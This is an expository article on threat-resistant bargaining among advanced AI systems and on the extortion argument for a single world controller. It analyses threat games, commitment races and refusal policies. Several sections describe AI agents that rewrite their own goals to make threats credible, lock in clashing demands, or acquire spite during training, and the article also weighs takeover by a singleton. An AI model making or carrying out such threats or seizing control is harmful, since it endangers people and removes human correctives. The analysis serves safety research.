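# Threat-resistant bargaining and the extortion argument for a single world controller

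## How extortion is used to argue for a single controller

Threat-resistant bargaining is a family of proposals for how powerful agents could negotiate so that making threats brings no advantage, or so that threats made anyway do little harm. The agents are usually advanced AI systems, and sometimes the states, companies or groups those systems serve. The proposals come from a small literature in game theory and AI safety, and they bear on a larger dispute about whether many agents or only one should control the long-run future. If many agents with different values share the world, one may threaten to create whatever another most abhors, and may carry out the threat. In a world with one ruler, no rivals remain to extort each other. Anyone who takes threats seriously enough therefore has a reason to prefer one ruler, unless multiple agents could learn to bargain better. They could refuse to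 give in, use rules that keep threats from influencing the outcome, adopt decoy goals for threats to target, or agree in advance to make conflict less destructive.

### Threats, trades and singletons

A threat is a commitment by one agent, the threatener, to harm another, the target, unless the target concedes something, even though inflicting the harm would also leave the threatener worse off. Extortion is gaining a concession through a threat. An executed threat is one the threatener carries out after the target refuses.

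Threats can look like trades, since both can end with one party paying the other to behave differently. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animal suffering and Alice does not care at all. If Alice runs a harsh farm because it is cheaper, Bob can pay her to run a kinder one. This is a trade, and it leaves both better off than if they had never dealt with each other. Now suppose Alice has no interest in farming, but commits to mistreating a vast number of animals unless Bob gives her resources for a project he thinks is worthless. This is a threat, because she plans the cruelty only so that Bob will pay to prevent it. Whether or not he pays, Bob is worse off than he would have been without Alice.

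The extortion half of that example comes from *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They note that Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to withhold some good she could easily provide. They worry less about those cases because a threat to cause a specific harm generally gives more leverage for the same resources.

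*Credible Commitments*, a text on strategy in international relations, describes a further asymmetry: a threat leaves its maker worse off if it fails to move the opponent, while a promise does so if it succeeds. When a trade goes through, Alice has to pay for the kinder farm or forgo the savings. If she makes a threat instead, she pays nothing when Bob gives in, and she and the animals are worse off only if he refuses.

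The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "singleton" for the one-ruler alternative. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. In a multipolar world, by contrast, several independent agents hold power and none can overrule the rest.

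Bostrom's concept of a singleton covers much more than a world dictatorship. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise stays out of sight. Even a moral code could qualify, if it spread everywhere, enforced itself because its followers favoured one another, and prescribed enough to coordinate world society. This breadth makes a singleton easier to accept than it sounds. But a singleton is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because a government of the entire Earth would not be one if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach.

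### The argument and its premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. In a multipolar world, agents with different values will sometimes be able to profit by threatening one another, and some of them will do it.
2. Some targets will give in and lose resources. Others will refuse, and some threateners will then execute their threats.
3. The harm from this could outweigh much of the good in such a world, or all of it.
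4. A singleton would put an end to these threats, because no independent powers would remain to make them.

Therefore, other things equal, a singleton is better than a multipolar world.

Moorhouse and MacAskill provide most of the support for the premises about harm. Their essay, part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, is about how a civilisation whose members disagree about values could still reach a future close to the best possible. Trade is one of their main hopes. Suppose most people would be happy with a fairly ordinary utopia and a minority wants to maximise total wellbeing. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each side would get nearly everything it cares about. Superintelligent advisers might make unbreakable contracts. But technology that makes promises binding will also make threats binding. *Will morally motivated actors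 steer us towards a near-best future?*, a shorter summary from Forethought, describes the worry that groups will modify or bind themselves to produce what others regard as bad unless those others meet their demands.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how much damage this could do with a calculation in which executed threats take up 1% of all resources and the threateners use that 1% to produce the worst things they can. If bads and goods weigh equally, the future loses 2 percentage points of its value, one because those resources no longer produce anything good and one because they produce something bad instead. If bads weigh 100 times as much as goods, the 1% yields 100 units of bad while the remaining 99% yields 99 units of good, so the future as a whole is worse than nothing. More generally, if bads weigh *w* times as much as goods, the total turns negative once the share of resources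 going to executed threats exceeds 1/(1 + *w*), which is about 9% for a weight of 10.

The 2-point figure may understate the loss in the mild case, because it assumes that everyone else is using their resources about as well as possible. MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, given that humanity survives, at only 5% to 10% of what it could be. If the future reached 5% of its potential, and bads and goods still weighed equally, devoting the same 1% of resources to the worst possible outcomes would wipe out about a fifth of its value.

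Some people weigh bads this heavily because their ethical views give suffering priority. Others think there is a ceiling on how much good a future can contain but no comparable floor under how bad it can get. It might also turn out that terrible things take far fewer resources to make than wonderful ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the main types of view, assuming that executed threats use up a small but meaningful share of resources. A mostly great future stays likely on only one type, where value has a ceiling, goods and bads go into a single total, and bads carry no special weight. If goods and bads count separately and each has its own limit, a rich civilisation will probably reach both limits, for a net value of zero at best. If the bads have no limit, the future probably comes out negative. On views with no ceiling, where twice the resources can always produce twice the value,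 a mostly great future is uncertain even if bads get no extra weight, and unlikely if they do.

Without threats, the outlook is much better, and only the views that set no upper limit on value fail to reach a mostly great future through compromise. This contrast is the essay's best evidence that threats greatly affect the value of a multipolar world. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that value-destroying threats could leave the future "worse than extinction", and that people should try hard to prevent them even if doing so requires considerable sacrifice.

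None of this shows how likely the threats are. The 1% figure illustrates the arithmetic and is not based on an estimate. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they have not looked into the issue closely and that little has been published on it, partly because researchers are reluctant to publish when learning about threats can make people more likely to face them. The premise that harm could far outweigh good rests on a fairly solid ethical argument, if one accepts the weights, but the premises that agents will make threats and that those threats will be carried out rest on game theory and need separate support.

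### From the danger of threats to one ruler

Moorhouse and MacAskill list concentrated power among the obstacles to a good future, and they do not conclude that the world should have a single controller. They reason that if only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the correct moral views, and if none does, nobody will trade on behalf of those views. In their framework, preventing threats by putting a single controller in charge could easily be as bad as the threats themselves.

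They also reject the related idea that a person who expects others' values to diverge should grab as much power as possible. Suppose someone holds a billionth of the world's power and multiplies it a hundredfold. Even if nobody's values converge, this raises the value of the future by only about a millionth of what total control would give. If values do tend to converge under good conditions, ordinary efforts to bring those conditions about could plausibly do better. A footnote to the essay concedes that this reasoning only works for people who are not already extremely powerful. That is a large exception here, because the extremely powerful are the people in a position to set up a singleton.

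Bostrom comes closest to taking the further step of arguing for a single controller. He argues that a singleton, provided it is a good one, could solve coordination problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. His examples are arms races, a race to colonise space that uses up the resources being sought, extreme inequality after one party makes a technological leap, and evolutionary pressures that lead to dreadful outcomes. He does not list extortion, but it fits the pattern, because everyone in a world full of threats might prefer a world without them, and no one can bring that about alone. Still, Bostrom presents this as one consideration in favour of a singleton, and he sets out the case against at similar length. The extortion argument is therefore best read as a composite that takes its account of the harm from Moorhouse and MacAskill, who reject the conclusion,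 and its remedy from Bostrom, who was writing about other problems.

This preference for a single controller is different from a prediction that there will be one. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) observes that most discussion of advanced AI, at least until recently, has assumed that one system will end up in control, often because the first to improve itself rapidly would outpace all the others. Bostrom also thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating life will eventually form a singleton. Someone can expect this outcome and still dread it. A number of the readers who commented on drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a mostly great future, by working out what is valuable and coming to want it. Their favourable view of a single ruler rests on optimism about what dictators would learn and does not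 depend on threats.

Bostrom's own main objection to the remedy is that everything would depend on one singleton. When a single state goes bad, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it or intervene, and better-run societies nearby can serve as a model for reform. A singleton that goes bad faces none of these correctives, and improved surveillance and other security technology might keep it in place forever. A singleton may also be a tempting target. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay against centralisation, lists "irresistible honeytraps for external attacks or extortion" among the dangers of keeping technological capability in one place. This danger applies to a project that is still becoming a singleton and has many outsiders to worry about, since a true singleton has none.

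Extortion may be at its worst during the transition to a singleton. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* considers what nuclear-armed states would do if they caught one of their number secretly building a superintelligence and advanced weapons. They would probably escalate threats rapidly, then turn to sabotage or a pre-emptive attack. If that is right, anyone who pursues a singleton to escape extortion must first go through a period with more of it than usual. Bostrom similarly, but more mildly, warns of the harm in creating a singleton by force while others still have significant power, though he adds that trying to prevent one can also be harmful and risky.

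The premise about the remedy holds only in a fairly narrow sense. A singleton rules out threats between top-level powers, more or less by definition. But a controller with bad values could still do terrible things without threatening anybody, and the people living under it could still extort each other unless it stopped them, which it would presumably have the means to do.

### A threat game in three numbers

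*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a simple one-shot game that makes it easier to see when threats benefit the threatener and when they fail. The threatener decides whether to make a threat, the target decides whether to give in, and the threatener then decides whether to follow through. The outcome depends on how much the threatener demands and how much following through would hurt each side.

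In an invented example, the demand is worth R = 10 to both sides, so a concession moves 10 units from the target to the threatener. If the threat is carried out, the threatener loses C = 2 and the target loses H = 100. Extortion is frightening in cases like this, where the harm is far larger than the demand and the threatener loses little by inflicting it.

| What happens | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
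| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target concedes | +10 | −10 |
| Threat, the target refuses, the threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, the target refuses, the threatener carries it out | −2 | −100 |

At the last move, after the target has refused, the threatener loses 2 by carrying out the threat and nothing by walking away, so a threatener who cares only about these payoffs walks away. The target can foresee this and therefore refuses. The threatener can foresee the refusal, so it has no reason to make the threat. Extortion does not happen among agents like these, who cannot commit themselves in advance and have no future dealings to consider.

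Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst of nuclear strategy, explained in a 1959 lecture why threats are inherently implausible (Ellsberg 1968, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*). Carrying out a threat would also hurt the blackmailer, so it looks irrational, and the blackmailer must make it plausible anyway. Ellsberg listed four ways: the blackmailer can make an irrevocable commitment, put up a forfeit that is lost by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational for the blackmailer, or appear irrational (or, like Hitler, actually be irrational). The economist Thomas Schelling had laid the groundwork three years earlier in *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling 1956), which treated bargaining as a contest in which each side watches the other and acts on the expectations it creates. A central lesson of the essay is that a bargainer can gain by giving up its own freedom to retreat.

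Now suppose the threatener can bind itself in advance to punish a refusal. The target must choose between losing 10 and losing 100, so it pays. The threatener gains 10 and never has to spend the 2. The threat was worthless before and is profitable now only because the threatener can no longer back down. What each side wants and can do to the other hasn't changed.

The commitment need not be perfect, either, because the target does better to concede whenever it thinks the chance of execution is above R/H, which here is 10%. Nor does a threatener that is bound to carry out its threats need to be sure that the target will concede. If the target concedes with probability *p*, the threat earns 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive as long as *p* is above C/(R + C), or one in six. Suppose one target in five concedes. The threatener then executes four threats out of five, and targets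 lose an average of 82 per threat, but the threatener still makes an average profit of 0.4 and could keep making threats indefinitely.

Binding oneself in this way is hard for people but may be easier for software. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, suggests in its April 2026 agenda on one type of bargaining reform that AI systems might deploy subagents that must follow instructions others can audit. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) go further in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do more or less any intellectual task) could have reason to rewrite its own goals to become better at threatening and at resisting blackmail. For this to work, other agents would have to be able to see at least part of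 those goals. They would find an AGI's threats credible if they could see that it enjoys carrying them out.

### Why capable agents might carry threats out

With full information and perfect commitment, the target concedes and loses 10, and the threatened loss of 100 never happens. One might therefore expect clever agents to extort often but never carry out their threats, since doing so leaves the threatener and target a combined 102 units worse off than a concession or a retreat would.

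Political scientists call this the puzzle of war. War destroys lives and resources, so some settlement should exist that both sides prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives a simple example: if Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville, the two could divide what they are disputing in roughly that proportion instead of going to war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions, and argued that essentially two mechanisms explain why rational states fail to reach them. First, states have private information about their strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. Second, they may be unable to commit credibly to a bargain that both would prefer.

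Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), extends Fearon's list to AI systems. He mainly adds that agents can fail to coordinate, particularly by making commitments that clash, and that some agents may not mind conflict very much.

Private information creates the same problem for threats. Suppose only one threatener in twenty has bound itself to carry out its threat, and the target cannot tell it from the bluffers. The target loses 5 on average by refusing and 10 by conceding, so it sensibly refuses, but one time in twenty it loses the full 100. A committed threatener would like to prove its commitment, but every bluffer wants to look committed too. The threatener is also uncertain about the target, because a target that would concede has every reason to act as if it would refuse. A threatener that can see only how the target acts may guess wrong and issue a threat it then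 has to carry out.

Advanced AI might ease this problem. Clifton describes agents that copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other, reporting back only what is necessary to reach a deal. But he gives reasons to doubt that this will always be possible. Early on, AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can redesign themselves to be transparent, and an agent that stops to redesign itself could fall behind its rivals. Much later, a whole civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many things that no one can verify it without running enormous simulations.

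A threatener also needs to stay credible. Backing down after a refusal saves it 2, but if word gets round and even one later target that would have paid 10 refuses instead, the threatener loses more than it saved. A threatener with many future targets may therefore punish a refusal at a loss. Likewise, a target that expects many threateners has reason to refuse the first one and accept the loss of 100. When both are protecting a reputation, both are behaving sensibly, and the threatener carries out the threat. A threatener that has irrevocably committed itself to punishing refusal must also do so.

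Better commitment technology therefore has both benefits and risks. It would help with the second of Fearon's mechanisms, because agents that could bind themselves to peace would have fewer reasons to strike first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this worry to the race for superintelligence, where a state that is about to pull ahead cannot credibly promise not to exploit its lead. But Clifton points out that a partial improvement in credibility could make things worse by encouraging agents to commit to threats more often. Better commitment technology would also not resolve clashes between incompatible commitments.

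Clashing commitments may be the hardest cause to eliminate through design. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. Kokotajlo (2019) generalised this in *The Commitment Races problem*. Agents that decide purely by consequences tend to yield to commitments they already know about, so each wants to commit first. In the resulting commitment race, agents bind themselves early, when they know least about each other and have thought least about what they are doing.

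The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two AIs are dividing a contested resource. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it, but the other side can verify this only after a delay. Both lock in the demand before discovering that the other has done the same. The demands add up to 120%, and neither AI can retreat.

The two AIs cannot reliably avoid a clash by each demanding 60% *unless* the other has made an incompatible commitment. Each may reason that if the other can see it will back down, the other will exploit this by demanding a lot, so it is safer to keep its own demand unconditional. The threat game has the same structure. If the threatener commits to punishing any refusal and the target commits to never giving in, before either knows of the other's commitment, they end up in the bottom row of the table.

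Agents can clash even if neither is greedy or stupid. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each resolve, in self-defence, to punish bullies. One defines bullying as asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are formulas for a fair split, but they often give different results. When the two AGIs meet years later, each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they fight an all-out war because both have resolved to punish it.

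Kokotajlo responds to the objection that brutal threats and ruinous fights should be fairly rare among AIs because they are fairly rare among people. He replies that a program might need only a code edit to commit itself to lifelong revenge, which a person cannot do at will. Some AI systems may also be harder to retaliate against than any person. He adds that such threats and fights do happen among humans, particularly where there is no government. He described his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and was not certain the problem was a big one.

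The idea has held up reasonably well as theory. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), assumes that the agents' commitments are fully credible and that they have no private information in Fearon's sense, which rules out two common explanations for failed bargaining. Bargaining can still end with one agent locked into demanding 50% and the other 70%. In his model, an agent might shut off its own channels of information for a while so that the other side gains nothing by committing first. This defence is clever, but dangerous if both agents use it. The model shows that capable agents can end up with incompatible commitments, but not how often they would.

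Finally, some agents might carry out threats because they are spiteful enough not to mind doing so. In the threat game, a threatener that gains just 0.02 units of satisfaction for each unit of harm to the target gets 2 units from carrying out the threat, which offsets what it loses by doing so. Clifton thinks that pure spite, where an agent simply wants to minimise what another gets, is unlikely. He worries more about milder forms, because training could produce them by accident. If developers select the AI systems that score best *relative to their opponents*, a system can get ahead by hurting the others as well as by doing well itself.

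### Two kinds of loss

In the threat game, Bob loses 10 if he concedes to extortion and 100 if Alice carries out her threat. A concession moves resources from Bob to Alice without destroying anything, so how bad it is for the world depends on what each of them would have done with the 10. Carrying out the threat destroys 102 in total and benefits nobody.

Concessions can do harm even if no threat is ever carried out. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people with the correct moral views may be less willing than others to make threats. If so, extortion in a multipolar world would steadily shift resources away from the people who would use them best, and those people could lose most of what they have while the world stayed at peace.

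Reducing one of the two losses can increase the other. A target that always pays never suffers an executed threat, but it attracts every threatener who hears about it. If it never pays, it keeps its 10 each time but loses the full 100 whenever someone carries out the threat anyway.

Bob can use the same accounting to decide whether to prefer a singleton. Suppose that everything he owns is worth 50 units and that the controller would be someone like Alice, who is indifferent to animals. Bob would lose all 50, more than any single act of extortion could take from him. But nobody would have a reason to torment animals to influence him, because he would have nothing left to give. If he thinks that keeping his 50 in a multipolar world means a better than even chance that one threat is carried out, the singleton is better for him. The singleton is no longer better if the bargaining policies can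 lower that chance enough, or if the controller turns out to be worse than indifferent.

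## Refusing to give in to threats

The most direct way to prevent threats from being carried out is to give nobody a reason to make them. A refusal policy is a commitment never to concede to threats, however bad the consequences in a particular case. It doesn't reduce the harm if a threatener goes ahead anyway, so its only benefit is deterring threats.

### When a threat stops paying

In the threat game, Alice demands R = 10 from Bob. If she carries out her threat, she loses C = 2 and Bob loses H = 100. When she is bound to carry it out if he refuses, the threat benefits her on average only if the chance that he concedes is above C/(R + C), or one in six. If he is certain to refuse, she would lose 2 by threatening him, so she leaves him alone, provided she understands this.

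The harm H does not appear in the formula. Alice would gain nothing by threatening something a hundred times worse if her target is certain to refuse. A worse threat helps her only if it makes a concession more likely, and carrying it out may hurt her more.

Threats are harder to deter when C, the threatener's own loss from carrying them out, is small. If Alice lost 90 instead of 2 by executing the threat, she would need a nine-in-ten chance of a concession to break even. Bob could then give in almost 90% of the time and still make the threat unprofitable, which would protect him well against a threatener who goes ahead regardless. With C at 2, he can give in only just under one time in six. Against a threatener who always goes ahead, he would still lose about 85 on average, not much better than the 100 he would lose by refusing every time.

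Bob can also raise C by promising to retaliate. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice can press a button that destroys $10,000 of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of her money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press his button after she presses hers, executing the threat costs her $2,500 and him $11,000. Under the formula, she then needs a 71% chance that he will concede, up from 33%. But his promise deters her only if she believes he would spend another $1,000 on revenge after losing $10,000.

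Economists have applied similar reasoning to governments and hostage-takers. *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) examines when a government would want to commit in advance to never negotiating. In its model, terrorists consider their chances of taking hostages and of winning the negotiation, and attack if the expected payoff is positive. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) lists what must be true for a no-negotiation pledge to stop attacks. The terrorists must believe the pledge and gain only from a concession, both sides must have all the relevant information, and the government must spend enough on protection to make hostage-taking fail. Sandler and Arce doubt that any of these conditions holds in practice.

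The condition about the terrorists' gains is the most worrying for refusal policies in general. A fanatical group may fully believe the pledge and attack anyway, because even a failed mission brings publicity or martyrdom. In the threat game, this benefit is subtracted from C, the cost of carrying out the threat. Once the benefit exceeds that cost, the group gains from the threat even if nobody ever concedes, so refusal does not deter it.

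### When only some targets refuse

Suppose Alice now faces a large population in which a share *q* refuse and the rest concede. She cannot tell them apart, and she always carries out her threat against those who refuse. She earns 10(1 − *q*) − 2*q* per threat on average, so she keeps threatening people until *q* passes 5/6. Up to that point, each additional refuser makes targets worse off on average, because that person loses 100 instead of 10.

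| Share who refuse | Alice's profit per threat if she cannot tell who refuses | Average loss per target if she cannot tell | Average loss per target if she can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | 5.2 | 46 | 6 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 82 | 2 |
| 90% | −0.8, so she makes no threats | 0 | 1 |

When the share who refuse rises just above 5/6, the average loss drops from about 85 to zero. For anyone worried mainly about threats being carried out, the worst case is therefore a share just below 5/6. Even universal surrender would be better, because no threats would be carried out.

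Getting past the threshold is a collective problem. With 100 targets, Alice still makes a total profit of 4 from threatening everyone if 83 refuse, but she loses 8 if 84 refuse, so the 84th refuser protects the whole population. The first 83 each end up 90 worse off than if they had paid, so a self-interested target would not want to be one of them. Above the threshold, no threats arrive, so being willing to refuse brings a target neither loss nor gain. A population could therefore drift back below 5/6 without anyone noticing until the threats resumed.

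The calculation also assumes that Alice knows *q*. If she underestimates it, she will make threats that lose her money, and targets will lose 100 each time she carries one out. If refusers also punish extortionists, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests they might, C rises, which lowers the threshold. At C = 10, it would be enough for half the population to refuse.

Visible commitments change the result, as the last column of the table shows. If Alice can see who refuses, she threatens only people who will give in. Each refuser is safe immediately, however few others refuse, so an agent now has a selfish reason to adopt the policy. The average loss falls steadily as the policy spreads. The only people who do worse than they would if commitments were hidden are those who still give in when most others refuse, because Alice can now identify them.

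Visibility need not be perfect. If Alice mistakes one refuser in twenty for a conceder, a refuser loses 5 on average, half of what a conceder loses. Refusing stops being worthwhile if she makes this mistake more than one time in ten. But conceders also want her to think they refuse. If announcing a policy is enough to convince her, everyone will announce it, she will learn nothing from the announcements, and the population will return to the outcome in the third column.

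An AI system might have something better than an announcement. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI could publicly rewrite its goals so that giving in to blackmail is very bad by its own lights. Blackmailers who could inspect the change would expect no payment, even for a threat the AGI found entirely credible. They add that blackmail is hard to define, so the AGI might have trouble ruling it out while remaining willing to, say, bribe some of its enemies into an alliance. (Telling a threat from a hard bargain is a problem for every policy that treats the two differently.)

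### The argument from decision theory

The arithmetic so far explains why Bob would want a policy of refusing threats, but not why he would stick to it. Once Alice has bound herself and made her threat, he can lose 10 by giving in or 100 by refusing. On the usual account of rational choice he should give in, and Alice knows this.

The AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the usual account. Their *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a blackmailer who has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, nothing else can stop it. The blackmailer does not want to ruin herself, so she first predicts, perfectly, whether the victim would pay on receiving the demand, and runs the program only if the victim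 would.

Most decision theorists endorse causal decision theory, which would have the victim consider what paying and refusing would each cause. The program is already running, so paying saves $999,000, and the victim pays. The blackmailer ran the program because she foresaw this. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such a victim would happily have paid beforehand for a way to bind herself to refuse.

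Under functional decision theory, an agent instead considers what would happen if her whole decision procedure gave a different answer. The blackmailer's prediction depends on that procedure, so a different answer would have meant a different prediction. If the procedure leads her to pay, the blackmailer makes the demand and she loses $1,000, whereas if it leads her to refuse, the blackmailer never makes the demand. She prefers the second outcome, so she refuses even after receiving a demand. She doesn't need to commit to refusing in advance, because her decision procedure already leads her to refuse.

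Soares and Fallenstein had made a similar case earlier in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). They argue that an agent should choose a policy, a complete plan for what to do on each possible observation, and judge that plan as a whole. Theories built this way are called updateless because the agent chooses its plan before taking any observation into account. A plan that includes paying when blackmailed leads to blackmail, so the best plan is one that refuses to pay.

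Functional decision theory recommends paying if blackmailers mistakenly target refusers often enough. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Refusing then loses $900 on average, less than the $1,000 demand, so an agent following the theory still refuses. She would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, which must be a misprint for 0.11%.) The limit is R/H, the demand divided by the harm. In Bob's case it is 10%, the same figure at which refusing stopped being worthwhile when Alice could misread him.

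The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, calls this advice "insane". If a blackmailer could ruin you and asks for a single payment of $1, Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, provided you are certain that nothing similar will ever happen to you again. Refusing would then send no useful signal to anybody. People who refuse are seldom blackmailed, but you already are, and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other would accept.

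Schwarz also questions the claim that functional agents do better. Among people facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better than those who refuse. Functional agents look better only if we also count the threats they never received. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent for a lifetime of encounters should count those, but he thinks she could instead build an ordinary causal agent with a strong sense of pride, one that would rather ruin both itself and the blackmailer than submit. Blackmailers would avoid this agent too, and its refusal would be rational by anyone's standards because it really would prefer that outcome.

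The philosophical dispute over decision theory matters less for preventing extortion than it seems to. A threatener cares whether the target will refuse, but need not care whether the refusal comes from an unusual decision theory, a proud temperament or a contract. DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that agents who follow causal decision theory can commit in advance to resist exploitation, so there is no clear reason to expect agents who follow functional decision theory to end up with more resources.

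Decision theory might also restrain threateners. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers an updateless agent who reasons that, before it knew its place in the world, it was as likely to become a target as a threatener. If its decision to extort is correlated with similar decisions by others, it may do better never to extort anyone, even when it holds the stronger position. This would keep threats from being made, but it requires the agents' decisions to be strongly correlated. A threatener with unusual values or design could doubt that its decisions are correlated with anyone else's.

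### Which side adapts to the other

In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the blackmailer runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. But a threatener can also choose a policy as a whole. If the blackmailer had resolved to run the program whatever she predicted, a victim who follows functional decision theory would pay, because she would lose $1,000 by paying and $1,000,000 by refusing.

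The choice between policies can be written as a payoff table, like the original threat game. Alice either threatens only those she predicts will pay, or threatens everyone and always carries out her threats. Bob either pays when threatened or always refuses. Each cell lists Alice's payoff first and Bob's second.

| | Bob pays when threatened | Bob always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens only those who will pay | +10, −10 | 0, 0 |
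| Alice threatens everyone and always executes | +10, −10 | −2, −100 |

Two of these outcomes are stable, meaning that neither Alice nor Bob can gain by changing policy alone. In one, Alice is selective and Bob refuses. In the other, Alice threatens everyone and Bob pays. Advising each of them to choose the best policy does not determine which outcome they reach, because each one's best policy depends on the other's.

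*Factors of extortion scenarios* comes to the same conclusion about agents who can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might give up on seeing that the target will refuse, but at first sight it is just as plausible that the target gives in on seeing that the threatener will carry out the threat. Ellsberg ended his lecture on blackmail with a similar thought, but his reason was that each side's payoffs are subjective estimates. He concluded that successful blackmail is an art that takes more than logic.

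The table contains one argument in Bob's favour. Whatever he does, Alice earns at least as much by threatening selectively as by threatening everyone. Threatening everyone benefits her only if Bob learns of the policy and gives in. But Bob's refusal has the same weakness, because it helps him only if Alice can predict him and so threaten selectively. If she can't, she must threaten blindly or not at all, and Bob never gains by refusing. He loses 100 instead of 10 if she threatens him, and refusing makes no difference if she doesn't.

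The outcome therefore depends on who can predict whom, and it may favour the *worse* predictor. If Alice can predict Bob perfectly and he cannot predict her at all, his commitment influences her but hers has no effect on him. *Factors of extortion scenarios* applies this to advanced AI systems that can predict people but that people cannot predict. The people might have the advantage in that one respect.

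Both agents therefore want to keep their own policy fixed and have the other adapt to it, and each can claim to have committed first. The dates of their commitments do not settle the matter. If Bob commits on Monday and Alice commits on Tuesday without knowing what he did, his commitment had no influence on hers. A functional agent can also claim that its refusal was in force all along, since anyone who understood its decision procedure could have worked it out. A functional threatener can make the same claim about her resolve to carry out the threat. In a commitment race between two such agents, there may be no fact about who was first that both have reason to accept.

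DiGiovanni thinks people often overlook this and assume that if an agent settles on a sensible policy, the other side will choose its own best response. "You shouldn't be extremely confident" of that, he writes, given that you have declined to adapt to *them* for fear of exploitation. Two updateless agents who both avoid reacting to each other's demands are again playing Chicken, choosing simultaneously. The more each expects the other to swerve, the bolder it will be, and their expectations may not match.

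Agents could avoid this problem if all capable agents reasoned about bargaining so similarly that each could treat its own decision as settling everyone's. DiGiovanni also doubts this will happen. Agents may have to make high-stakes decisions long before they reach the limits of intelligence. Two agents could share a decision theory in principle but differ in how they model the situation or which evidence they consider relevant. There may also be no single best way to bargain for them to discover, because what works depends on which other agents they meet.

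Yudkowsky has objected to part of this picture in a discussion of Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. He argues that an updateless agent never needs to fear information or hurry to commit before learning too much, because it can learn whatever it likes and then do what its earlier self would have wanted on learning it. Others could punish it for knowing things only by behaving "perversely", which would harm them too. Soto replied that he agrees about learning, but that the agent must still decide whether to let its *actions* depend on what it learns about the other side. If it does, it can avoid a clash, but others may exploit its flexibility. The right balance depends on the agent's prior beliefs, and agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

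Soto seems to have the stronger argument here, at least about threats. A general policy of carrying out threats is profitable on average as long as more than one target in six gives in. Carrying one out against a committed refuser still looks perverse, since Alice loses 2 and gains nothing, but an agent could adopt the policy for ordinary reasons and then meet a refuser.

Greater intelligence may not help. Soto compares the problem to playing Go against a copy of yourself, which gets no easier as you improve, because your opponent improves too. Smarter agents will find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. He allows that the first effect might outweigh the second, but regards this as an extra assumption. DiGiovanni rejects the idea that decision theory guarantees that very capable agents will avoid catastrophic conflict, but he expects them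 to avoid it in most cases, partly because aggressive demands are risky and fewer agents will accept them.

### When the threatened harm is enormous

A promise to refuse is easiest to believe when refusing would do little harm to the person who makes it. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that a threat can work even if carrying it out would badly hurt the person who makes it, provided the other side believes it. The same is true of a promise to refuse. Bob could in principle deter Alice from threatening a harm a thousand times larger than her demand, but she will wonder whether he could really bring himself to refuse.

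The temptation to give in is H − R, the amount Bob saves by paying once the threat is real, which is 90 in the original game. He could try to bind himself by putting up a forfeit that he would lose if he paid, but it would have to be worth more than 90, and everything he owns is worth only 50. Concern for his reputation might give him another reason to refuse. But refusing once leaves him 90 worse off than paying, so protecting his reputation is worthwhile only if it spares him more than nine later payments of 10.

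Refusal is much harder to justify for someone who gives suffering great weight. Suppose Bob weighs the torment of animals a hundred times as heavily as before, so that H is 10,000, while the resources Alice demands are still worth 10 to him. His temptation to give in is now 9,990. Refusing for the sake of his reputation is justified only if it prevents more than 999 later concessions.

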